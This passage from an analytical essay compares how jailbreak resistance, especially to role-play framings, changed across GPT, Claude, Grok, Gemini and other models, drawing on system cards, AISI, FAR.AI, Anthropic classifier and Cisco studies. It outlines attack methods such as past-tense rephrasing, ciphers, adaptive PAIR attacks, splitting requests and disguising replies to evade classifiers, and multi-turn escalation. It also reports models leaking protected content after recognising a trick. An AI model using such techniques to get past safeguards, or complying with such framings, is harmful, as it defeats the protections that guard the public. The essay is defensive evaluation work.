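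In the safety-relay results, the open models still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones during role-play. They failed mainly because they didn't use that distinction to decide whether to refuse. Training that only teaches such a model to recognise more kinds of harm or more kinds of story might leave this weakness in place, while strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing might protect the model against new stories.

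Either kind of training could explain the Claude models' resistance, and it is impossible to tell which from their replies alone. Anthropic and OpenAI could make the same internal measurements on their own models, using stories absent from training. Generalization would be more likely if the distinction stayed strong up to the start of the answer, and patching would be more likely if it stayed strong only for familiar kinds of story.

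## How resistance changed from one version to the next, and whether the figures can be compared

Outsiders can't look inside the leading closed models, so most evidence of progress comes from test scores for successive versions. OpenAI publishes jailbreak results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. Scores rose and fell slightly between versions until GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced the test partway through. An independent team that ran identical tests on older and newer models found much larger gains, but the models in each pair are less comparable than readers might expect from their names.

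### OpenAI's own scores

For the jailbreak test in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had a grading model check whether each reply broke the company's policies. The two main GPT-5 models are GPT-5 Main, a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers and succeeded o3. The table gives the percentage of replies that the grader considered safe.

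| Subject of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Main | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 93.7 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Violence | 95.5 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 98.1 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Sexual content | 96.1 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

Results on this test changed little between generations. GPT-5 Main did slightly worse than GPT-4o on three of the four subjects, and GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than o3 on all four. On non-violent crime, unsafe replies fell from 1.5% with o3 to 0.5% with GPT-5 Thinking, a drop of two-thirds but only one percentage point. The difference between the fast and reasoning models was larger than the change in either type from one generation to the next.

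GPT-5 Main's flat score counts slightly against the generalization reading, because OpenAI used its new safe-completion training on all the GPT-5 models. In a separate test based on realistic conversations, GPT-5 Main handled requests about illegal activity better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI credits the new training. But GPT-5 Main also got worse at prioritizing system messages over a user's instructions, an ability that should help a model resist alter-ego prompts.

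Scores this close to 100% leave later models little room to improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company switched to a harder test before it launched GPT-5.4. In the new test, an attacker pursues a harmful goal over several messages and can change approach along the way. The attacker's strategies come from OpenAI's red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

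The next table lists the published comparisons in order. It also uses OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). "Instant" models are the fast ones in ChatGPT.

| Newer model, compared with | Test | Newer model's result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Main, GPT-4o | Known jailbreaks | About the same |
| GPT-5 Thinking, o3 | Known jailbreaks | Slightly better |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.1 Instant | Difficult conversations (not a jailbreak test) | Better in four categories, worse in four |
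| GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Difficult conversations (not a jailbreak test) | Better in eight categories, equal in one |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | New multi-message jailbreak test | Worse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | New multi-message jailbreak test | About the same |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline tests, automated attacks, internal and outside testers | "Significantly more robust" |

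The two GPT-5.2 rows measure how models handle difficult requests, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. They do show that a point release can improve results in one category and worsen them in another. From GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant, the share of safe replies fell from 92.3% to 85.2% on hate and rose from 83.6% to 93.6% on self-harm.

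GPT-5.5 Instant is a clearer case of a newer model doing worse on jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges the drop but calls the results "directional rather than definitive", partly because of how the test works. It reports a worst-case score that depends on the attacker's budget, and at a high budget the model has to withstand every jailbreak scenario. If a model resists each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

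probability of resisting all *k* attempts = *p*ᵏ

A model that resists 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them, and one that resists 98% has a 13% chance, so a one-point difference per attempt becomes a gap of more than 20 points. Grading errors compound in the same way. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, even a model that never gave a harmful reply would pass all 100 attempts only 37% of the time. The worst-case score is therefore a noisy way to compare two similar models, though it is a realistic measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve.

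OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the full set of safeguards it uses in production, and it had made most of its improvements for that release to those filters outside the model. The product as a whole may therefore have become more resistant, even though the test result was flat.

Astra's gain is the largest that OpenAI claims in the series. Refusals rose sharply on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, and OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer conversations. Some of its evidence comes from jailbreaks used in earlier test periods, where better results could reflect patches for known attacks rather than broader resistance. The tests also include new attacks by OpenAI's latest automated attackers, which might help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's overview doesn't give separate results for the old and new attacks, or a figure for jailbreaks that use stories and characters.

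### The same tests on older and newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 46 tests on 121 models. Three of the tests concern jailbreaks. One uses manipulative instructions and role-play, based on the attack types that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Another hides requests in ciphers. The third, PAIR, is an automated adaptive attack.

The paper's main tables use labels such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but its appendix shows that many of the models were small versions. The table below uses their actual names and gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted. The last column gives the average score on four tests of whether a model answers harmless prompts.

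| Model | Manipulation and role-play | Ciphers | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.1 | 71.6 | 41 | 67.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 | 82.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 68.4 | 73.7 | 0 | 94.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 | 88.2 |

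Each of the newer models resisted at least 96% of the role-play and manipulation prompts. Developers had had two years to study these attacks, so this result would be expected whether the models had learned to resist such attacks in general or had only been patched against known ones.

The adaptive attack, PAIR, is more informative because it writes new prompts for each model. Resistance to it rose in all three families, as we would expect if safety training had generalized. If developers had only patched known prompts, new ones should have kept working about as well as before. Developers had known about PAIR since 2023 and could have trained against its style, but a model would benefit from that only if it recognised the style in prompts it hadn't seen.

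The differences between companies support the investment explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted the adaptive attack more often than the newer Grok 4 Fast, and twice as often as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 20. Grok 4 Fast also comes closest to the pattern that patching would produce, because it blocked almost all the older prompts but failed against 77% of the adaptive attacks.

Size alone doesn't explain these differences. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with only 4 billion parameters resisted 97% of the adaptive attacks. Deniz and colleagues ran this model on their own machines, so a company's external filter can't explain the result. They tested the closed models with the providers' filters on, which may account for some of the gains.

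Not every family improved steadily. The average score of Google's small open models on the three jailbreak tests fell from 67.0 for Gemma 2 to 48.0 for Gemma 3, then rose to 73.6 for Gemma 4. Comparing only two consecutive versions would show either a sharp decline or a sharp rise, depending on the pair.

The difference between the two OpenAI models probably overstates the change between generations. GPT-5 Mini is a small version of GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI lists o4-mini as GPT-5 Mini's predecessor. GPT-4o's successor is GPT-5 Main, which scored about the same as GPT-4o on OpenAI's own test. The jump from 5 to 75 therefore combines a new generation with a switch to a model that reasons before answering. The Claude pair is better matched because both models belong to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest tier.

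The Claude results are also the best evidence that a model can resist more attacks without refusing more harmless prompts. Haiku 4.5 answered more harmless prompts than its predecessor overall, though it did worse on two of the four tests. GPT-5 Mini and both newer Grok models answered fewer than the older models in the table, so part of their added resistance may come from refusing more often in general.

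Deniz and colleagues' view is close to the patching reading. Within a jailbreak test, the average model's best and worst categories differed by 47 points. They interpret this gap as overfitting, in which models learn to refuse familiar kinds of attack without learning a broader principle. That is plausible, but some attacks are stronger than others, and even a model with a consistent grasp of harm would do worse against those. The average also covers dozens of small open models, so it isn't a good guide to the leading ones.

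### Does reasoning always help?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which allowed a comparison across the two companies. OpenAI (2025) published its half as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Both companies' results suggest that models that reason before answering resist jailbreaks better. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models' training.

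For the main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and altered each in about 20 ways. It scored every model on the most harmful tenth of its replies. The reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) were fairly robust, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before answering, were clearly weaker.

DAN-style prompts largely failed on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Rephrasing a harmful question as one about the past worked best against them, a simple change that resembles the historical settings of Time Bandit. Both models sometimes treated such questions as educational. o3 resisted them better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied.

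A second test gave a different result. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without revealing answers, then sent it messages designed to extract the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ, but OpenAI also reports that the Claude models did better in one jailbreak scenario with reasoning disabled. OpenAI's reasoning models did very well in the tutor test and its other models less well, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on how a company trains its models to reason.

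Models sometimes failed even after reasoning correctly. In another test, Opus 4 had to protect a password. It recognised that a message was a trick and decided to return an empty reply, but then quoted the password while explaining that the message didn't match it. The small open models in the safety-relay study also often failed to act on what they had recognised.

The tutor test is also one of the few that compare different kinds of role-play. All the models resisted seven prompts that assigned them a fanciful new role, such as a superhero or a game-show participant. The prompts that worked on most models made small, believable changes to the situation, often with a hint of authority or urgency. The most successful prompt, which worked on all but one model, was a calm message presented as coming from a colleague reviewing the tutor's methods.

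The "harmful" content was only the answer to a maths problem, and models may resist more strongly when asked about weapons. Still, the results fit the wider history of fictional jailbreaks, in which plausible scenes kept working for longer than DAN.

### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

A success rate can also mislead if it counts replies that are useless to an attacker. A model may take on the character and stop refusing, but write something vague or wrong, like DAN Heavy's nonsense malware.

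OpenAI based its older jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the StrongREJECT finding that many published attacks got answers that complied in form but were of lower quality than a harmless prompt would have produced. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded these attacks as full successes.

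Tests that use the StrongREJECT name can measure different things. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI checked whether each reply broke its policies, which even a useless reply can do. In its exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI graded how harmful each reply was and averaged the worst tenth of the scores. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared directly.

Researchers call the loss of quality in a jailbroken model's answers the jailbreak tax. According to Zhu and colleagues, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues earlier found that the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and that attacks in which a model rephrases the request, including PAIR, were at the high end. GPT-4o failed 95% of PAIR attacks in the *aiXamine* results, but many of its answers may have been much less useful than one would expect from that figure.

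Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Instead of asking for dangerous information, they placed harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, inside each jailbreak and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark. Their measure was:

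relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak × 100%

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. These are relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as a 33% loss. Even with a jailbreak around the question, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

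These averages mostly reflect ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. The researchers list some form of persona in only seven, of which five also used a cipher and two also used instructions meant to override the safeguards. None was an ordinary story or script, so the 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 isn't an estimate of the loss caused by fiction.

Jailbreaks without ciphers are a better guide. In the representative examples that Zhu and colleagues plotted, the loss from techniques such as role-play and injected instructions fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and stayed below 10% for the stronger models. This is probably because a capable model can easily follow a character's instructions in plain English, whereas decoding a cipher takes effort away from the question. So if a story gets past a strong model's safety training, the fiction itself probably won't make the answer much worse.

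A lower success rate therefore doesn't guarantee lower risk. Suppose an older model answers 10% of disguised requests, but only a fifth of its answers are accurate enough to use, while a newer model answers 4% and three-quarters are usable. The older model gives usable harmful answers to 2% of requests and the newer one to 3%. Safety training may counteract this increase, since a model can write the requested story but leave out the dangerous details. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers about biological weapons were less severe than o3's, for example. Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because their questions were harmless, so there were no dangerous details to leave out.

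A jailbreak also has to get past any outside filter. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and ran the resulting exchanges through Anthropic's classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded it. One that presented the request as part of a government biosecurity drill evaded it 84% of the time on two of three models, but lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. The most effective attack used no fiction. It placed text found by automated search before the question, evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases, and lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

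### How a trend line can mislead

Model names don't reliably identify the version researchers tested. Known jailbreaks mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 after its November 2023 update, but they had worked well on an earlier version of GPT-4. Comparing those two versions would have made the older generation look far safer.

Companies also withdraw old versions, so outsiders can no longer test them. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from recent snapshots of earlier models, which may differ from the versions it first released. Deniz and colleagues tested GPT-4o in November 2025, a year and a half after its launch. If OpenAI had strengthened the model in the meantime, their figures would understate how much had changed since its release.

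A test can also become too easy to show how much models differ. This happened with OpenAI's test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. On the older version, GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.1% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100%. On a newer version with stronger attacks, they resisted 56.8% and 91.0%. OpenAI's first jailbreak test had probably also become too easy by the time of GPT-5 Thinking.

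Replacing an easy test with a harder one creates a different bias if testers build the harder test from an older model's mistakes. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other, and testers keep only the prompts the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI says it built its test of difficult conversations around cases its existing models handled badly, so later models are likely to appear somewhat better on it even if they are no better overall.

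Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In one test from the exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI sent Claude attack messages that people had found by working on particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points.

If testers use the best attacking program available at the time on each new model, the attacks' success rate may stay flat or rise even as the models become more resistant. This makes Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 hard to interpret. Using the same old attacker on every model makes the scores comparable, but newer models may have learned to resist that particular attacker.

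Automatic graders can misjudge one model more often than others. When OpenAI staff read the replies in the exercise with Anthropic, they found that the grader often scored tactful redirections as compliance, and did so more often for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 than for other models. They concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between these models and OpenAI's reasoning models. A company that trains its models to redirect users instead of bluntly refusing could therefore see its scores fall even as its models become safer.

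### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test of role-play jailbreaks would run dated versions of old and new models at the same time, with the same settings and judges. It would use two kinds of attack. In the first, writers would prepare stories without seeing any model's replies, and testers would send identical texts to every model to see whether newer models resisted them better. In the second, an adaptive attacker would get the same number of attempts against each model and could look for that model's own weaknesses. This would show how much protection remained against a determined attacker.

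Each harmful request would also have to be tested on its own, as a baseline. Testing the same stories with harmless requests would show whether a model had learned to judge the request or merely to refuse stories. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused the stories even when the requests were harmless.

The judges would need to score how useful an answer was as well as whether the model complied, and people would need to read a sample of replies from every model. A tester would also need roughly 1,500 separate requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 5% to 3%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Many published jailbreak tests are smaller. For example, PAIR's scores in *aiXamine* are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 requests per model.

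Testers could use the stories for only one round, because the developer of a closed model can see any prompt that testers send it. They would have to write new stories for the next generation and retest the older models with them. For closed models, developers would have to give testers access to versions they had withdrawn.

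## Whether the gains come from training, outside filters or developers' effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards, which few outside testers can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked, and the jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

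Finding a jailbreak had become much harder in at least one area, requests for help with biological misuse. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the older one in 10 minutes with an already public attack. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times as much work.

Part of that increase could come from patching. The expert spent the 10 minutes applying an attack that someone else had invented, whereas the seven hours included inventing one. Merely blocking the public attacks would therefore have forced the expert to spend longer. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so they may also come from different companies. Davies, who presented the same result, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" but says his team's methods grew more sophisticated each time defences got better. The newer system might have taken even longer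 to break with the methods of six months earlier.

AISI credits the progress to safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed or report whether any of the successful attacks used fiction.

### Capability, companies and subjects

AISI and Davies rest their case that capability alone doesn't make models harder to jailbreak mainly on the contest with Gray Swan AI. AISI puts the link there between resistance and scores on the science test GPQA at an R² of 0.097. R² measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line, in this case with one point for each model:

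R² = 1 − (variation in resistance left over around the line ÷ total variation in resistance)

An R² of 0.097 means that differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in resistance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. The remaining 90% could come from training, filters, the choice of attacks or noise, and R² doesn't show how much each contributes. The figure is therefore evidence against capability as the main cause, but not direct evidence for developers' effort.

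The better evidence for developers' effort is how much resistance varies between subjects and between companies. On one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A general improvement in recognising disguised requests should have raised resistance on those other subjects as well. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. AISI attributes the variation to companies building some defences for a single subject and choosing which products get the strongest ones. It also notes that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a company can block more requests without annoying ordinary users.

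Neither AISI nor Davies compares these results with a measure of developers' effort, such as staff time or spending. They have worked with several of the companies and know more than most outsiders about what the companies did, but readers have to trust their account of the role effort played.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have improved much less. According to the published summary of Davies' talk, they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Users can switch off any filter and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't patch copies that others have downloaded. Open models are therefore a poor test of how well training alone protects against malicious prompts, since attackers don't have to rely on prompts. When Deniz and colleagues left the weights unaltered, a small Qwen model with no company filter resisted 97% of adaptive attacks,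 so training alone can evidently block many attacks.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses the same attacks to compare different companies' models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues published results for four companies' flagship models, which they tested with requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Of their 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside an invented document. The others modify an attack by adding a persona, encoding the text or sending a fixed follow-up message.

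The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain under the same rule, then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. A reply counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

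| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, but none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models were flagships on sale in the same month, so their age can't explain a difference that large.

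The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. Universal jailbreaks could also exist despite the zeros. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked, there would be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and 1,000 random draws would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. A smaller share would be even easier to miss. The expert's 500 failures make this less plausible, but they came from one person, who wasn't tailoring the attacks to either model.

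Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models. This may be why they found no universal jailbreak for two models, although AISI had broken every system it tested. AISI's experts could spend hours studying one system's replies, while FAR.AI's attacks did not change in response to what the model wrote.

The earlier versions Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so the test was too easy to show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models had improved. The Grok versions are more informative. In biology, 10 of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. Training the model to judge any disguised request should have helped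 in all five domains, so an improvement only in biology looks more like targeted work. The counts can't show whether the company changed the model or its filters.

### What the leaderboard reveals about role-play

The techniques include narrative and role-play framings, but the public report doesn't show how much these contributed. Timm and colleagues estimated the effect of individual techniques by taking the success rate of random attacks that used a technique and subtracting the success rate of those that didn't. In the published results, they identified the techniques by number instead of name, and they share an unredacted report only with governments, developers and established security researchers.

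An attack can also use role-play in more than one way, for instance as a story that contains the request and a persona that supports it. An estimate for the persona alone would therefore miss part of role-play's effect. The public results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do show that no tested combination, with or without role-play, reached the 75% threshold.

The researchers also asked each model to label the plain requests as harmful or safe. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled almost all of them harmful, although the researchers counted a blocked query as a harmful label. Outside biology, Gemini's system blocked almost none of the plain requests before the model ran, so the model itself probably produced most of the labels. Yet Gemini gave harmful help on many of the same requests once the researchers disguised them. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar gap in small open models between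 recognising harm and refusing.

### Where the companies blocked requests first

FAR.AI's baseline tests are a rare source of data on filters. The researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak and recorded how often the system rejected it before the model wrote anything. The table shows the percentage blocked, averaged across their two sets of requests.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
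|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| Chemical | 39 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| Explosives | 0 | 0 | 8 | 100 |

Biology is the only subject on which all four systems blocked most requests in advance, and the only one on which random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini or Grok. This suggests that filters account for much of the resistance to jailbreaks on biology, though a company worried enough about the subject to filter it has probably also given its model more safety training on it.

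The results for GPT-5.6 Sol complicate that explanation. Its system let nearly all the plain chemical requests through to the model, but no attack became a universal jailbreak. Either the model's own refusals were strong or another filter caught the answers later. Early blocking wasn't enough to protect Grok. Its system stopped 39% of the plain chemical requests, but chemistry was still the cheapest subject to jailbreak, at about $102.

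The zeros for biology are less certain than the rest because the automatic grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, according to a human check of a sample of 600 replies. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%, below the threshold. The grader's mistakes probably cluster on borderline replies, and ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so the mistakes can't fully explain the zeros. But the test may have missed some biological jailbreaks.

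### How a filter deals with a story

A fictional frame can make a harmful request look acceptable to the model, but it does much less to change the finished text. If a character recites working instructions for a weapon, the reply still contains those instructions, and a filter that scans replies can check for them regardless of the plot.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) introduced two filters, one that checked the user's prompt and another that checked the reply as the model wrote it. To train them, the company wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, separate from the document that describes Claude's values, and used it to generate artificial examples. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. The filters of 2023 had barely affected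 DAN and similar prompts.

This first version added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public contest that offered rewards for breaking it found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer with riddles, metaphors or innocent names for chemicals. A story could contain such a disguise, and a classifier that checked only the reply might not flag it.

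Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. In tests by human attackers, the older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the new classifier had 2 in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unimportant because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on the strength of its classifier. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't test whether the choice of model matters.

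The version that Anthropic described in January 2026 starts with a cheap check on every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger one. The cheap check is a probe, a small formula applied to the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. In its simplest form:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers at one token, *w* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying σ, so that a single odd word wouldn't get a whole reply flagged. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier.

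Such a probe could help with the failure that Chowdhury and colleagues found, because it can act on a sign of harm inside the model even when the model complies. It also blurs the boundary between training and filtering, since it depends on what the model has learned to represent. Nobody has published a test of this probe on role-play alone.

On a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing required. Human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, which counted as a serious failure, but none that got answers to all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. An intermediate version had passed the same kind of test, but experts outside the reward programme later found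 universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. With more hours, attackers could also find universal jailbreaks for its successor.

A filter that attackers can evade may still reduce harm, because evading it often makes the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply cut Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Ordinary role-play reduces a strong model's accuracy much less, as Zhu and colleagues found, but it doesn't hide the harmful text from the filter. However, they also found a machine-written attack that evaded Anthropic's classifier with little loss of accuracy.

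### Why tests of a whole product can't separate the causes

A simple calculation shows why the overall success rate of attacks on a commercial chatbot can't reveal how often the model refused and how often a filter stepped in:

success rate = share of attacks the model complies with × share of those replies the filters miss

About 86% of jailbreak attempts worked on Anthropic's unguarded model, and its first classifiers missed about 5.1% of those, so about 4.4% of all attempts succeeded against the guarded model. An unfiltered model that complied with 4.4% of attempts would get the same score, but its resistance would come entirely from training, whereas nearly all of the guarded model's would come from filtering.

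A developer could separate the effects of training and filters by running the same attacks on an old and a new model, with the filters on and off. Suppose the attacks' success rate falls from 20% to 2% with filters, and from 40% to 30% without them. Training has then reduced the model's failures by a quarter, while the share of failures that get past the filters has dropped from one in two to one in fifteen. Most of the tenfold drop is therefore due to the filters, although someone who tested only with the filters on might have credited the model.

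For adaptive attacks, the tester would have to run a separate search with the filters off. An attacker who has to get past both the filters and the model's training may settle on a disguise that gets past the filters but is far from the one that works best against the model alone. Replaying those prompts on the model without filters would make its training look stronger than it is.

Anthropic's comparison of 86% with 4.4% isolates the filter's effect, but for only one model generation. OpenAI's jailbreak scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come closer to measuring the model's own resistance, because the company tested it without all its production filters. A full comparison would also have to use fictional frames and report those results separately, which neither company has done.

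This calculation has no separate term for effort because a company can put effort into either training or filters, so evidence that effort matters doesn't favour one over the other.

### Cisco's tests over several messages

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. According to The Next Web's summary, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, the researchers gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions. The summary doesn't mention role-play. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, said no model could be completely protected from a persistent enough user.

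The Next Web also reports that attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time across the 15 models Cisco tested. Those figures match *Proprietary Problems*, a broader Cisco study from May, Conley and Chang (2026), which covered many kinds of harm. The 88% is so probably not a success rate for biological weapons, despite The Next Web's headline. Without the number of attempts or the level of detail in the answers, the biological test shows only that some conversations got past the safeguards. This is compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, since an attack can work on a few questions and still fall far short of 75%.

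The May study does report role-play separately. It covered 6,986 attacks in conversations where the attacker could adapt after each reply. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists the five main strategies as role-play, ambiguous context, recasting a refused request, splitting up a task and gradual escalation. Role-play had the highest average success rate, 29.89%, and gradual escalation the lowest, 20.04%. But within every strategy, the strongest and weakest models were at least 79 percentage points apart, so success depended far more on the model than on whether the attack used role-play.

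| Model | Single message, success rate (%) | Several messages, success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |

Conley and Chang say that their results describe the underlying models rather than finished products with content filters and custom instructions. Differences in their results are therefore more likely to reflect training than differences on FAR.AI's leaderboard are. Turning on Grok's reasoning halved its failures in conversations of several messages, without a new model version or filter.

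In the multi-message tests, the newest GPT and Claude flagships in the study did no better than their predecessors. Attacks succeeded about as often on GPT-5.4 as on GPT-5.2, and more often on Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) than on Opus 4.5. With only about 97 conversations per model, the difference between the two Claude versions may be due to chance, but neither company's results show steady improvement. For Amazon, the attack success rate fell from 28.87% on Nova Lite to 7.89% on the newer Nova 2 Lite. The single-message and multi-message tests used different attacks, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the gap between their results. On Amazon's three Nova models, the single-message attacks succeeded more often.

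Conley and Chang conclude that protection has to move outside the model, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion because, as the article also notes, the findings feed into its own AI security product. But AISI's results and Anthropic's tests of its classifiers also support adding protection outside the model.

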